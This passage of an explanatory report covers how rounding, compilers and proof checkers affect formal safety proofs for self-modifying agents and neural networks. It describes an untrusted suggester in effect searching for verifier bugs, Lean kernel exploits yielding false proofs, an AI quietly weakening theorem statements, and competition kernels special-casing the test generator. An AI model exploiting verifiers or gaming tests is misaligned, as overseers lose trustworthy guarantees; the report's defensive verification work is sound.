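This means the machine's answer is the exact sum, rounded once. Similar theorems cover subtraction, multiplication, division by a nonzero number and fused multiply-add. Together with the usual bound on R, these theorems imply the standard model of rounding error, so it no longer has to be assumed.

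The theorem needs the condition that the result be finite. Let x and y both be the largest finite 32-bit number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Their encoded sum is infinity. On the left-hand side, val has to return a real number for every string of bits, and FloatLib assigns 0 to infinities and NaN. R has no upper limit, so the right-hand side is about 6.8 × 10³⁸. Without the condition, the theorem would claim that 0 = 6.8 × 10³⁸.

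Anyone using the theorem must therefore prove that results stay in range. For a loop, this usually means finding a bound that holds in every iteration. Some operations need no such proof. For example, when two positive numbers are within a factor of two of each other, their difference cannot overflow, and FloatLib's theorem for this case assumes only that the inputs are finite.

A proof that an implementation matches a specification doesn't show that the specification matches IEEE 754. George and colleagues checked the specification with TestFloat, an independent test suite, and found no differences in 102,454,320 evaluations. About 96% of these tested fused multiply-add, leaving 4.3 million for all other operations. The tests used the logical model and not every fast implementation, which is reasonable because the proofs show that the implementations match the model. The tests still cover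 only a sample of inputs, since 32-bit addition alone has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs.

In another comparison, George and colleagues tested FloatLib against SoftPosit, an unverified library for *posits*. Posits are an alternative to IEEE floating point that concentrates its precision near 1. In nearly 33 million evaluations, the libraries disagreed on only seven distinct inputs, and George and colleagues traced the disagreements to bugs in SoftPosit. A shorter test could easily have missed faults this rare.

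FloatLib's verified code is slow. In the paper's benchmark, it took 139 nanoseconds to do a 32-bit addition, while SoftFloat, an unverified software library, took 23. At 139 nanoseconds each, a billion additions in sequence would take over two minutes, and a language model with a billion parameters needs roughly that many to produce one word. FloatLib can also use the processor's own arithmetic, but then the result has no certificate.

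### Lean's own floating-point numbers

Lean has long had built-in floating-point numbers for ordinary programs, but its logic did not define them, so, according to earlier versions of Lean's manual, nobody could reason about their values without extra axioms. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release of 10 August gave the 32-bit and 64-bit types a logical model. Lean's kernel can now prove, for example, that the floating-point sum 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 by calculating both sides.

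Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, made smaller additions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists named constants for infinity and NaN and new conversions from integers. The release also connected the model to the conversions between floating-point numbers and fixed-width signed integers. Definitions for these already existed, but Lean was not yet using them.

Anyone who writes a specification with these types has to choose between two kinds of equality. Logical equality compares bits, so NaN equals itself and 0.0 differs from −0.0. IEEE equality gives the opposite answer in both cases. A theorem that a successor's output "equals zero" could therefore include or exclude −0.0, depending on which equality it uses.

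The model covers only operations that work identically on every platform Lean supports. The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers* lists the four basic arithmetic operations, square root, comparisons and various conversions. All other operations, including trigonometric functions, are opaque to the kernel, so it cannot prove even that sin(0) = 0. Lean's native_decide command can prove this, but it relies on compiled code being correct, and Trail of Bits obtained its false proof through that reliance. The exponential function isn't on the list, so the model cannot be used to prove what the softplus derivative returns at x = 100.

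FloatLib only partly verifies such functions. It provides intervals proved to contain the true exponential or logarithm of a rational number, but its fast binary versions are approximations with no proof that they round correctly.

Lean's manual recommends developing a large library separately rather than building it on Lean's model, then proving that the library agrees with the model and transferring the theorems. FloatLib does this for addition and subtraction of finite numbers, square roots, and conversions from integers.

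### One network, several kinds of arithmetic

Certigrad's proof and its running program used different numbers. TorchLean, a system by George and colleagues, makes this difference explicit by letting one definition of a neural network take several meanings. A typical layer computes

bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ,

where x is the input and W and b are the layer's constants. The type of number is a parameter of the definition, so the same formula can describe a calculation with reals, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals.

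| Kind of arithmetic | Purpose | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Reference meaning and derivatives | The exact mathematics |
| Reals, rounded after every operation | Bounds on rounding error | Finite results only |
| Bit-level 32-bit model | Exact results, including NaN and infinity | Core operations, but not their agreement with hardware |
| Intervals | Bounds over a region of inputs | Basic operations, whose intervals contain the real-number result |
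| GPU code | Speed | Nothing |

TorchLean has two models of 32-bit arithmetic because they suit different proofs. Its documentation page *FP32* describes the rounded-reals model as a tool for bounding error over long calculations. That model leaves out special values such as NaN, which the bit-level model handles. Theorems connect the two models when every result is finite.

The proofs don't cover the code that runs on graphics processors, or external libraries such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices. For each such routine, TorchLean specifies what the routine should compute and under which conditions, such as a particular rounding mode and order of addition. Developers can test whether the routine meets this specification, but until someone proves that it does, this remains a named assumption.

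Running the bit-level model instead of the hardware would remove this assumption, but it is far too slow for most uses. In one experiment, a small step in refining a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long. For speed, TorchLean's own checker used ordinary floating-point arithmetic on a set of 30 benchmark problems, so those results depend on arithmetic that the proofs don't cover, although the system makes this easy to see.

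### Designs that use integers

Another option is to design the successor with numbers that a machine can store exactly. If the shutdown counter is a 32-bit integer that never has to exceed 20,000,000, the proof and the processor can use the same addition, and the only extra step is to prove that the counter stays in range. The same approach works for fixed-point numbers, as long as the design accounts for the rounding of products.

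Neural networks can use integers too. A *quantised* network stores its weights and intermediate values in a few bits each, often eight, to save memory and time. Hardware typically multiplies the weights by the values and adds up the products in 32-bit integers. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2¹⁴ in absolute value, so a 32-bit total can hold 131,071 of them without overflow. Sums up to that length are exact, and the order of addition makes no difference because integer addition is associative.

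The network still has to convert each total back to eight bits before the next layer by rescaling it, rounding it and cutting off values that are too large. A proof about the running network has to model these steps. If it does, the theorem applies to the function the program computes. A certificate for the original floating-point network does not apply to the quantised one, because quantisation produces a different network.

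Exact proofs about quantised networks can be harder to find than proofs about idealised networks over the reals. For a real-valued network, finding an input that breaks the specification is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that the same task is PSPACE-hard for bit-exact quantised networks with specifications written in terms of bits. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems lie outside NP.

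If the widths of all the numbers are fixed in advance, the problem stays in NP, because anyone can check a proposed bad input by running the network. The extra difficulty has to come from specifications that describe very wide numbers compactly, so the result does not mean that every 8-bit network is harder to verify than its real-number version. The result is also a worst case, and the paper offers techniques that made verification much faster in practice. A parent agent could leave the search to its suggester and only check the finished proof, although a short proof may not exist.

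### Why the order of operations has to be fixed

A theorem about exact floating-point results needs a program that gives the same result every time. TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* notes that the 32-bit value of a simple sum Σ wᵢxᵢ depends on the order of addition and the use of fused operations. If the order can vary, the theorem has to cover every possible order, which the verifiers tested by Szász and colleagues failed to do.

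The order changes easily in language models. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and had it always choose the most likely next word. This should produce the same text every time, but they got 80 different texts.

The main cause was that a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how its kernels divide long sums into parts. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. He and colleagues wrote kernels that add in the same order regardless of the number of requests. All 1,000 texts were then identical, but the model ran more slowly.

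The order of addition matters when a successor's safety proof depends on exact outputs. If the parent's proof that the successor refuses a certain command assumes the order used on an idle server, the successor might still accept the command on a busy server, where the order can differ. Fixing the order prevents this because the program then computes a single function of its input. That function may still be unsafe or inaccurate, and a new chip or kernel can change the order.

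Exact accumulation avoids the problem without fixing the order of additions. The posit standard provides a wide accumulator called a *quire*, with 512 bits for 32-bit posits. Every product of two posits is a whole-number multiple of the same tiny unit, so adding products in the quire is integer addition. George and colleagues prove in the FloatLib paper that a quire can add up to 2³¹ − 1 products exactly, in any order. The machine rounds only once, when it converts the total back to a posit.

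### The costs of exactness

Proofs about rounding involve many special cases. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a programming languages student at the University of Washington describes asking Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, to translate eight theorems about rounding into Lean. The student had already proved them on paper. The first few took less than an hour, but all eight took nearly two working days and more than 5,000 lines of Lean.

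Much of that time was spent on errors in the original paper. The AI kept adding assumptions to some of the theorems. When the student asked it to remove them, it eventually produced a counterexample, which showed that the paper had not fully defined one of its rounding rules. A second counterexample involved numbers with only one digit of precision. The proofs would have taken the student much longer without help, so proofs at this level of detail probably take less work now than they used to. But someone still had to notice that the AI had changed the theorems. In a suggester-verifier agent, the parent sets the statement in advance, which prevents the suggester from weakening it but makes any mistake in the statement more serious.

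Some theorems about real numbers have no exact floating-point version. Certigrad's theorem is about gradients, and a function defined only on a finite set of floating-point numbers has no derivative in the usual sense. TorchLean also proves that its method for computing gradients is correct over the reals. A useful claim about the gradient a machine computes needs both the real-number proof and a bound on how far the computed gradient can be from the real-number gradient.

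An exact theorem can also be tied to one number format. If a successor switches from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers to save memory, a real-number theorem about its design may still be true, but an exact theorem about 32-bit results no longer applies. The range of possible formats is growing. FLoPS, a Lean formalisation by Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), covers P3109, a planned IEEE standard for low-precision arithmetic. The standard defines a large family of formats, some with a single bit of precision. It also allows *saturation*, which replaces results that are too large with the largest available number, and *stochastic rounding*, which rounds up or down at random.

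Under stochastic rounding, the same input can give different results. FloatLib makes exact theorems possible by treating the random bits as an explicit input, so that each operation is an ordinary function. A theorem must then either hold for every possible string of random bits or be a statement about probabilities.

General theorems reduce the work of changing formats. Flocq's bound on rounding error holds for any precision p, so a parent could prove a result once for all p above some minimum and reuse it whenever a successor changes format. The minimum is needed because familiar results can fail in very small formats. According to George and colleagues, FLoPS shows that a standard bound for an algorithm that splits a number into a leading part and a remainder can fail when the precision is one bit.

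## Keeping the real-number proof and bounding the error

A parent agent can also prove the property for real numbers with some slack, then prove a *deviation bound*, a limit on how far the machine's result can be from the real-number result. If the slack is larger than the bound, the property also holds on the machine, which establishes the third premise of the four-premise argument. The earlier motor example relied on the unproved assumption that rounding changes the force by at most 0.01 newtons. A proved deviation bound would replace that assumption.

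### The error in a sum of products

Suppose a controller calculates the motor's force as a *dot product*, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are sensor readings and the w's are fixed weights. Each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so it picks up at most n rounding factors of the form 1 + d, with |d| ≤ u. Rounding therefore changes its contribution to the total by at most a proportion

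γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

and it changes the whole sum by at most

γₙ · (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

Murray uses the bound in this form, with a very small extra term for underflow. The bound holds for any order of addition, because each product goes through at most n − 1 additions.

With 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, γₙ is about 0.00006. If the absolute values of the products add up to at most 500 newtons, the error is at most 0.03 newtons. A proof that the exact force never exceeds 99 newtons then guarantees that the force computed by the machine is at most 99.03 newtons, below the safe limit of 100. The calculation cannot overflow because none of its values come near 10³⁸.

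Now suppose the products are much larger but mostly cancel, so that their absolute values add up to 50,000 newtons. The exact force still never exceeds 99 newtons, but the error bound is about 3 newtons, so the check fails. 64-bit arithmetic would reduce the bound to about six billionths of a newton. In 16-bit arithmetic, γₙ is about 0.63, so even the controller with the smaller products would have an error bound of over 300 newtons.

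### Tools for deriving bounds

Interval arithmetic can automate much of this work, because the range it gives for each intermediate result also bounds the rounding error there. Its main weakness is that it does not account for how quantities are related. If x lies between 2 and 4, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0.

Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, present a tool that reduces this problem, built for the proof assistant Coq. Their example comes from a simulation of an oscillator and calculates

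x + h · (v + (h/2) · (3 − x)),

with h = 1/32, x between 2 and 4, and v between −2 and 2. The error is the difference between the machine's result and the exact one, so x appears in both. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent and cannot rule out an error of about 2. VCFloat2 cancels the matching terms first. This leaves little more than d₂x + (d₁ + d₂)v/32, where d₁ and d₂ are individual rounding errors, and interval arithmetic can then prove that the total error in 32-bit arithmetic is below one four-millionth. The bound applies only while x and v stay in their ranges, which needs its own proof.

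Appel and Kellison combine such a bound with two other proofs. One shows that a C program exactly implements a floating-point description of it, and the other shows that the same formulas, computed with real numbers, solve the original problem accurately enough. Since all three proofs are in Coq, they can form one theorem about the C program, with no informal step from real numbers to machine numbers.

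*Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011) used Gappa, an older tool, within Coq to bound the rounding error of a C program that simulates a wave. A separate proof covered the method error, which comes from calculating the wave only at certain points and times and would remain even in exact arithmetic. Karl Sims's simulated creatures exploited an error of that kind, so a bound on rounding alone would not have prevented that.

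Many programs need the same few error bounds, which libraries can supply. *LAProof*, by Kellison, Appel and colleagues, provides machine-checked bounds for dot products, with and without fused multiply-add, and for matrix operations. According to Rocq Prover's *package rocq-laproof*, the library also contains proofs that C programs for linear algebra correctly implement the algorithms (Rocq is the new name for Coq).

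A proved bound covers every input that meets its conditions, while a test covers only the inputs tried. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited a competition for fast GPU kernels in which some participants used AI coding agents. The task was QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two factors of a standard form, and the organisers set explicit limits on the error. The five highest-ranked kernels passed every competition test, and the winner ran 107 times faster than the baseline.

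The audit then ran 1,050 cases from the organisers' test generator. The winner failed 155, the other four kernels failed between 3 and 357, and the baseline failed none. Four of the five kernels contained special code for the kinds of matrix that the generator produces. A deviation bound for these kernels would also have had to cover other matrices.

Few such proofs exist in Lean, however. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas, but Fountoulakis and colleagues found only 13 about finite precision or the reliability of numerical methods. They are building a separate Lean library that includes selected results from all 28 chapters of Higham's textbook.

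### Robustness certificates that allow for rounding

For neural networks, Murray adds a deviation bound to the earlier Lipschitz check, margin > L · ε.

The network as the machine runs it has a Lipschitz constant, because the number format allows only finitely many inputs, but the constant would be too large to certify anything of interest. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 1 + x rounds to 1 when x = 2⁻²⁴, but to 1 + 2⁻²³ when x is the next larger number in the format, which is 2⁻⁴⁷ greater. The output moves about 17 million times as far as the input, whereas over the reals they move equally far.

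Murray therefore keeps L for the real-number network and limits the rounding error separately. The certifier goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. It bounds the size of the values that enter the layer, for every image within distance ε of the given one.
2. It checks that no product or sum in the layer can overflow.
3. It bounds how far the layer's output can be from its real-number value.

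The overflow check has to come before the new deviation bound, because the standard model of rounding error applies only to finite results. The check uses the previous layer's deviation bound, which isn't circular because the first layer receives the exact image and starts with a deviation of zero.

If D is the deviation bound for the values entering a layer, the bound for the values leaving it is

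αD + β.

The factor α bounds how much the layer can magnify earlier errors. It is slightly larger than the layer's *spectral norm*, the most that the layer's weights can stretch any list of values. The term β covers the layer's own rounding errors and grows with the size of the values.

The final layer turns these bounds into limits on the error in the margin. Let E₀ be the limit for the original image and E₁ the limit for every image in the region. The real-number margin at the original image is at least the computed margin minus E₀. Moving to another image in the region reduces the real-number margin by at most L · ε, and returning to machine arithmetic there costs at most E₁. The certificate is therefore valid if

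computed margin > L · ε + E₀ + E₁

for every rival class. With the earlier figures, a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the two error limits must add up to less than 0.5.

The error limits, unlike L, depend on the large constants that Murray used to amplify rounding in the altered networks. The new certifier issues no certificates for those networks at the standard radii. An untrusted suggester could still propose one of them as a successor, but could not get it certified.

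The worst-case bound is often far larger than the actual error, and measurements before deployment can tighten it. Murray runs the same network on the same image in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit result is provably close to the real-number result, so the error of the 32-bit run is at most the measured difference between the runs plus the small error bound for the 64-bit run. This bound covers only the original image. For the rest of the region, the certifier uses the 64-bit run to measure the size of the values in each layer, adds the most they could change within the radius, and recalculates the deviation bound from these smaller sizes.

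### How many certificates the method loses

Murray compared the number of certificates with and without the allowance for 32-bit rounding. HIGGS is a particle-physics data set, and the two EMNIST data sets contain handwritten characters.

| Data set | Certified over the reals | With the worst-case bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
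| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST ByClass | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST Balanced | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The method loses few certificates on most data sets, but it loses more than half on CIFAR-10 unless it uses measurements. The bound on rounding error grows with the size of the input, while L · ε grows with the radius. For CIFAR-10 the input is about 207 times as large as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST ByClass. The network's size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST ByClass network has the same architecture and loses few certificates.

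Number format affects the results more than any other factor in the table. The method loses no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but produces none in 16-bit arithmetic. A deviation bound would be most useful in small formats, where rounding errors are much larger, but the method currently fails there.

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, also allows for rounding, but does so at every multiplication in its analysis. Its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore compared the new method with a modified version of ERAN that does the analysis in 64-bit arithmetic and deliberately undercounts the network's 32-bit rounding. The next table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified. The figures for the Lipschitz method use measurements.

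| Data set | Lipschitz method, reals | Lipschitz method, 32-bit | ERAN, reals | Modified ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

ERAN does better than the Lipschitz method on CIFAR-10 in real arithmetic, but loses over nine tenths of that result once it allows for rounding. Its allowances for rounding error compound through the analysis, whereas the Lipschitz method adds one error term to the final margin. ERAN also had the easier task, since the region it certified lay inside the one that Murray's certifier covered. But the networks' training kept their Lipschitz constants small, which probably favoured the Lipschitz method, so the comparison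 may not hold for networks trained in other ways.

The new certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Its own arithmetic must not introduce errors either, so it uses exact fractions for nearly everything. It computes the spectral norms in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error. This reduced the preparation time for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to about 20 seconds.

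Murray proved the theory in Rocq, including every numbered result in the paper. The certifier that produced the figures above is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and nobody has proved that it implements the theory. On three networks, its real-number part gives the same results as the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, and Murray audited the rest by hand. A parent agent that used this program as its verifier would have to trust the Python code as well as the theorems.

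### Rounding as an opponent in a game

A controller acts repeatedly, so errors too small to matter in one step might add up. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses this by describing control as a game. One player, Demon, chooses the control actions and tries to keep the system safe. The other, Angel, controls the environment and can change each action by up to δ. If Demon has a winning strategy, the system can stay safe forever despite errors of up to δ in each action, whether they come from rounding or from an imprecise motor.

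In the main example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a speed v towards it once every T seconds. A rule that allows any speed from 0 up to p/T is safe over the reals. But when the robot touches the wall, the rule allows only a speed of 0, which Angel can change to a small positive speed. Braking earlier doesn't solve the problem, because further errors can still push the robot forward. If the robot may also reverse, Demon can choose a speed low enough that T(v + δ) ≤ p, and this strategy wins as long as δ is at most half the maximum speed.

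Teuber and colleagues first check that the rule allows at least one safe action in every situation, whatever Angel does. They then check that a particular controller always chooses such an action. For the robot, with T = 1, they use the controller

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10)

and prove it safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the distance reading and the speed. The proof has very little slack. At the wall, the sensor may report a distance of 0.25, so the controller chooses a speed of about −0.256. An error of 0.25 then changes this to about −0.006, and the robot still moves away.

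The last step is to choose the number formats. The tuning tool Daisy searches for fixed-point formats whose worst-case error stays below δ. A 32-bit version of the robot's controller had an error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 processor cycles. Since the proof allows an error of 0.25, Daisy could use 17 bits or fewer for each number, which reduced the time to 30 cycles.

The method also worked on neural networks for a car's cruise control and for aircraft collision avoidance. For one cruise controller, an earlier safety proof had assumed the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate, so any braking error invalidated the proof. Teuber and colleagues changed the rule and proved the new version safe. Verifying this network, which has about 12,000 parameters, took about 9 minutes when accounting for errors and about 2 minutes otherwise. Tuning helped much less than it had for the robot, reducing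 the total number of bits by 2% to 6% and barely changing the running times.

These guarantees have no time limit because the proofs work by induction. If the robot is in a safe position before a control cycle, it is still in one afterwards, provided the errors stay within δ. The next cycle starts from the robot's actual position, so the proofs do not need to add up past errors.

### Where deviation bounds fail

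A deviation bound needs a separate proof that nothing overflows, because a result that overflows to infinity is infinitely far from the correct finite value. Murray's networks pass this check easily in 32-bit arithmetic, but a successor with larger values or a smaller number format might not.

*Discontinuous decisions* can turn a tiny error into a large one. Suppose a car brakes when the distance to an obstacle is below 10 metres and accelerates otherwise. A distance of 9.9999999 metres rounds to 10 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the car accelerates when it should brake. A larger safety margin in the real-number rule only moves the threshold, and rounding can still reverse the decision at the new one.

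Teuber and colleagues faced this problem with a second cruise controller, which chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. They proved that wherever a rounding error within the bound can change the choice, the new choice is also safe. If only one choice is safe, the parent has to require a clear margin and withhold its guarantee when the margin is too small, as Murray's certifier does. The required gain of 2e in the earlier rule for accepting successors serves the same purpose.

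Deviation bounds can also grow with depth or running time. If each layer of a network can double an error, 30 layers can multiply it by about a billion. The same recursion, αD + β, describes a program that repeats a calculation. With α = 1 the bound grows by β in every round, and with α above 1 it grows exponentially. If α is below 1, earlier errors shrink with each round, and the bound never exceeds β/(1 − α). Many iterative methods have this property. Tekriwal, Appel and colleagues proved in Coq that one of them, the Jacobi method for systems of linear equations, converges and is correct and accurate.

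The shutdown counter shows how pessimistic a general bound can be. After 10,000,000 steps, a 32-bit floating-point counter is still exact, because every value it has held is a whole number that the format can represent. The dot-product bound, applied to a sum of 10,000,000 ones, allows an error of more than 8 million. For this kind of program, an exact proof about the machine's numbers is simpler and far more informative.

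The dot-product bound covers every order of addition, unlike the interval methods that Szász and colleagues studied. But it assumes that the machine multiplies and adds in the ordinary way. The Winograd method, which caused the most false certificates in Jia and Rinard's experiment, combines the numbers differently and needs its own bound. Murray leaves hardware-specific kernels, fused operations and low-precision accelerators to future work. The Rocq proof covers only one fixed order of addition, and extending it to other orders relies on a standard textbook result.

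Even small departures from IEEE 754 can invalidate the proof. Murray's main theorems do not cover TensorFlow because it replaces subnormal numbers with zero. The experiments therefore ran the networks with different software. The paper derives a slightly larger error bound for systems that behave like TensorFlow, but this part of the theory has no machine-checked proof yet.

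## Compilers, runtimes and chips: what the proof still assumes

A theorem about a program's exact machine arithmetic still relies on the fourth premise, that the machine executes the program as written. Many pieces of software and hardware have to work correctly for this to be true. The pieces that a proof assumes are correct make up its *trusted computing base*.

Suppose a parent repairs the shutdown counter by storing it in a 32-bit integer, and a proof assistant accepts a proof that the successor stops after 20,000,000 steps. The trusted computing base includes the proof checker, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, the *runtime* (ready-made code that the program calls for services such as memory and file access), the operating system and the processor. A fault in any of them could keep the successor running. Further proofs can remove items from this list,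 as later work on seL4 removed the compiler, but each new proof rests on assumptions about the layer below.

### Errors in the proof checker

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), recommends a proof checker of a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit completely, and independent versions in other languages to cross-check it. Neither safeguard caught the bug behind the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026.

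Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains how an exploit got past the checks in Lean's kernel. When a proof takes a component out of a data structure, the kernel has to confirm that the value has that structure. Lean's kernel skipped this check in one kind of nested definition. The exploit also used the kernel's hashes, which are short, fixed-width numerical fingerprints of expressions. There are infinitely many expressions but only finitely many fingerprints, so some expressions must share one. The attacker constructed two expressions with the same fingerprint, and the kernel treated a value as something it was not.

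The forged proof passed Lean's strictest setting and Nanoda, an independently written checker. It added nothing to the list of axioms that Lean prints for each theorem. The other false proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, does show up in that list, because using native_decide adds an axiom about the compiled code. Trail of Bits therefore advises readers to follow Lean's guidance on validating proofs from outside.

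Lean's developers wrote a kernel fix the day they received the report. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists versions before 4.32.2 as affected. Brossard quotes de Moura's comment that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are good at exploiting such bugs.

A suggester that searches for proofs the verifier will accept is also, in effect, searching for errors in the verifier. Accepting only finished proofs would not have been enough to protect a parent from the Lean exploit. The exploit had to run its own code inside the Lean process, which this precaution would forbid, but Nanoda rechecked the finished definitions and theorems and still accepted them.

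### Verified compilers

A compiler rewrites a program extensively to make it faster, and a mistake can break code that was proved correct. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French computing research institute, comes with a proof in Coq that its translation preserves behaviour, meaning the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops. Roughly, if the source program never does anything undefined, every behaviour of the machine code is also a behaviour of the source program. This is a refinement proof in which the source code serves as the design.

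CompCert's proof covers floating-point arithmetic, which it defines using Flocq. The compiler does not regroup sums or turn x·x − x·x into a fused operation, although the C standard allows the fused operation. A theorem about the exact floating-point results of the source code therefore still applies after compilation.

A verified compiler does not help a theorem about real numbers, because it would preserve the original floating-point counter, which would still stall. CompCert defines signed overflow as wrapping round, so the midpoint in the binary search example would still be negative. When the program then looked up that position in the list, its behaviour would be undefined and CompCert's guarantee would no longer apply.

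Independent testing supports CompCert's proof. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated C programs. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but some in its front end, the part that reads the source code, which was unverified at the time.

CakeML is a functional programming language with a compiler proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. The compiler can compile itself inside HOL4, so nobody has to trust another compiler to produce the first working copy. Ramana Kumar, who worked on the suggester-verifier agent, was the lead author of the 2014 paper on CakeML's verified implementation, and the Botworld project also uses CakeML.

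CakeML's ordinary integers have no maximum. When a value is too large for one machine word, the compiled program stores it across several, and the compiler's proof covers the routines that do this. Therefore n + 1 > n holds in the running program as long as the computer has enough memory to store the numbers.

### Programs that run out of memory

The proviso about room appears in CakeML's correctness theorem as an exception. In outline, for a source program that cannot go wrong,

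behaviours of the machine code ⊆ behaviours of the source ∪ {early stops}.

In an early stop, the compiled program produces some initial part of the source program's output and then exits because it has run out of memory. It cannot continue with a wrong number, as it could if a counter wrapped round. The theorem doesn't limit how early the program can stop, so a compiler whose programs always stopped immediately would also satisfy it.

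If the source program never commands the motor to exceed 100 newtons, a compiled program that stops early won't either, because its output is an initial part of the source program's output. But a guarantee that the program will eventually switch the motor off is lost, because memory might run out before the program sends that command. The motor would then keep following its last command, so a device outside the program has to make stopping safe.

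How likely this is depends on what the program stores. A counter that goes up a billion times a second would take about 585 years to reach 2⁶⁴, and even then it would need only 65 bits. But an agent that archives a one-megabyte proof for every self-modification fills a terabyte after a million changes.

In 2020 Alejandro Gómez-Londoño, Magnus Myreen and colleagues made it possible to prove that a compiled CakeML program will not stop early for lack of memory. They defined how much space a program needs at each moment, counting only data it can still reach, since the runtime reclaims the rest. They calculate this in one of the compiler's intermediate languages, because the source code does not determine how data will be laid out in memory. They proved that if the need never exceeds the available heap and stack, the compiled program never runs out of memory. The method also works for programs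 meant to run forever, but someone has to prove the bound for each program.

CompCert's original theorem has a related gap. Its model of memory has no limit on the number of blocks a program can allocate, so nested function calls never exhaust the stack in the model, though they can on a real machine. In 2014 Carbonneaux and colleagues built a version of CompCert that converts a proved limit on nested calls into a limit on stack space in bytes. Like a proof that an integer stays in range or that a floating-point result is finite, these space bounds address a condition that the idealised theorem did not need.

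### The lean-zip experiment

In early 2026, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean set AI agents to work on zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten agents wrote a version in Lean, called lean-zip, with little human guidance. According to de Moura, it passed the original library's tests, and the agents then proved theorems about it. The main one is that for every sequence of fewer than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level,

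decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The one-gigabyte limit comes from the proof rather than the machine. De Moura explains that it bounds the proof's "fuel", which caps the number of steps a function may take so that Lean can verify that the function stops. He expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

The equation covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can supply a file that no correctly working compressor would produce. The equation would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing. De Moura's evidence that lean-zip behaves like the original library is that it passed the tests.

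*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation because the AI agent doing the testing (a version of Claude) might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect improper use of memory, and also wrote 48 files by hand that were meant to break the program. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

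It did find one in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Over the natural numbers, 24 + n is always large enough. The runtime did the addition in 64 bits, however, and for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from a file into them. Anything beyond the reserved space overwrites other data in memory, a fault that attackers often use to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file that claimed to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of compressed data was enough to cause it.

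The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of a read was potentially exposed. Lean's developers fixed it quickly. The release notes for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April (Lean, 2026), describe added arithmetic checks wherever the runtime reserves memory. The same request now causes an out-of-memory error, which is a kind of failure that CakeML's theorem permits.

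The second failure was in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser. It read a size from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the actual size of the file. A tiny file whose header listed a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program, whereas the ordinary unzip tool checks the size first. No theorems covered the parser, so no proof was wrong. Exact arithmetic would not have prevented the crash, because the requested size was far larger than the computer's memory.

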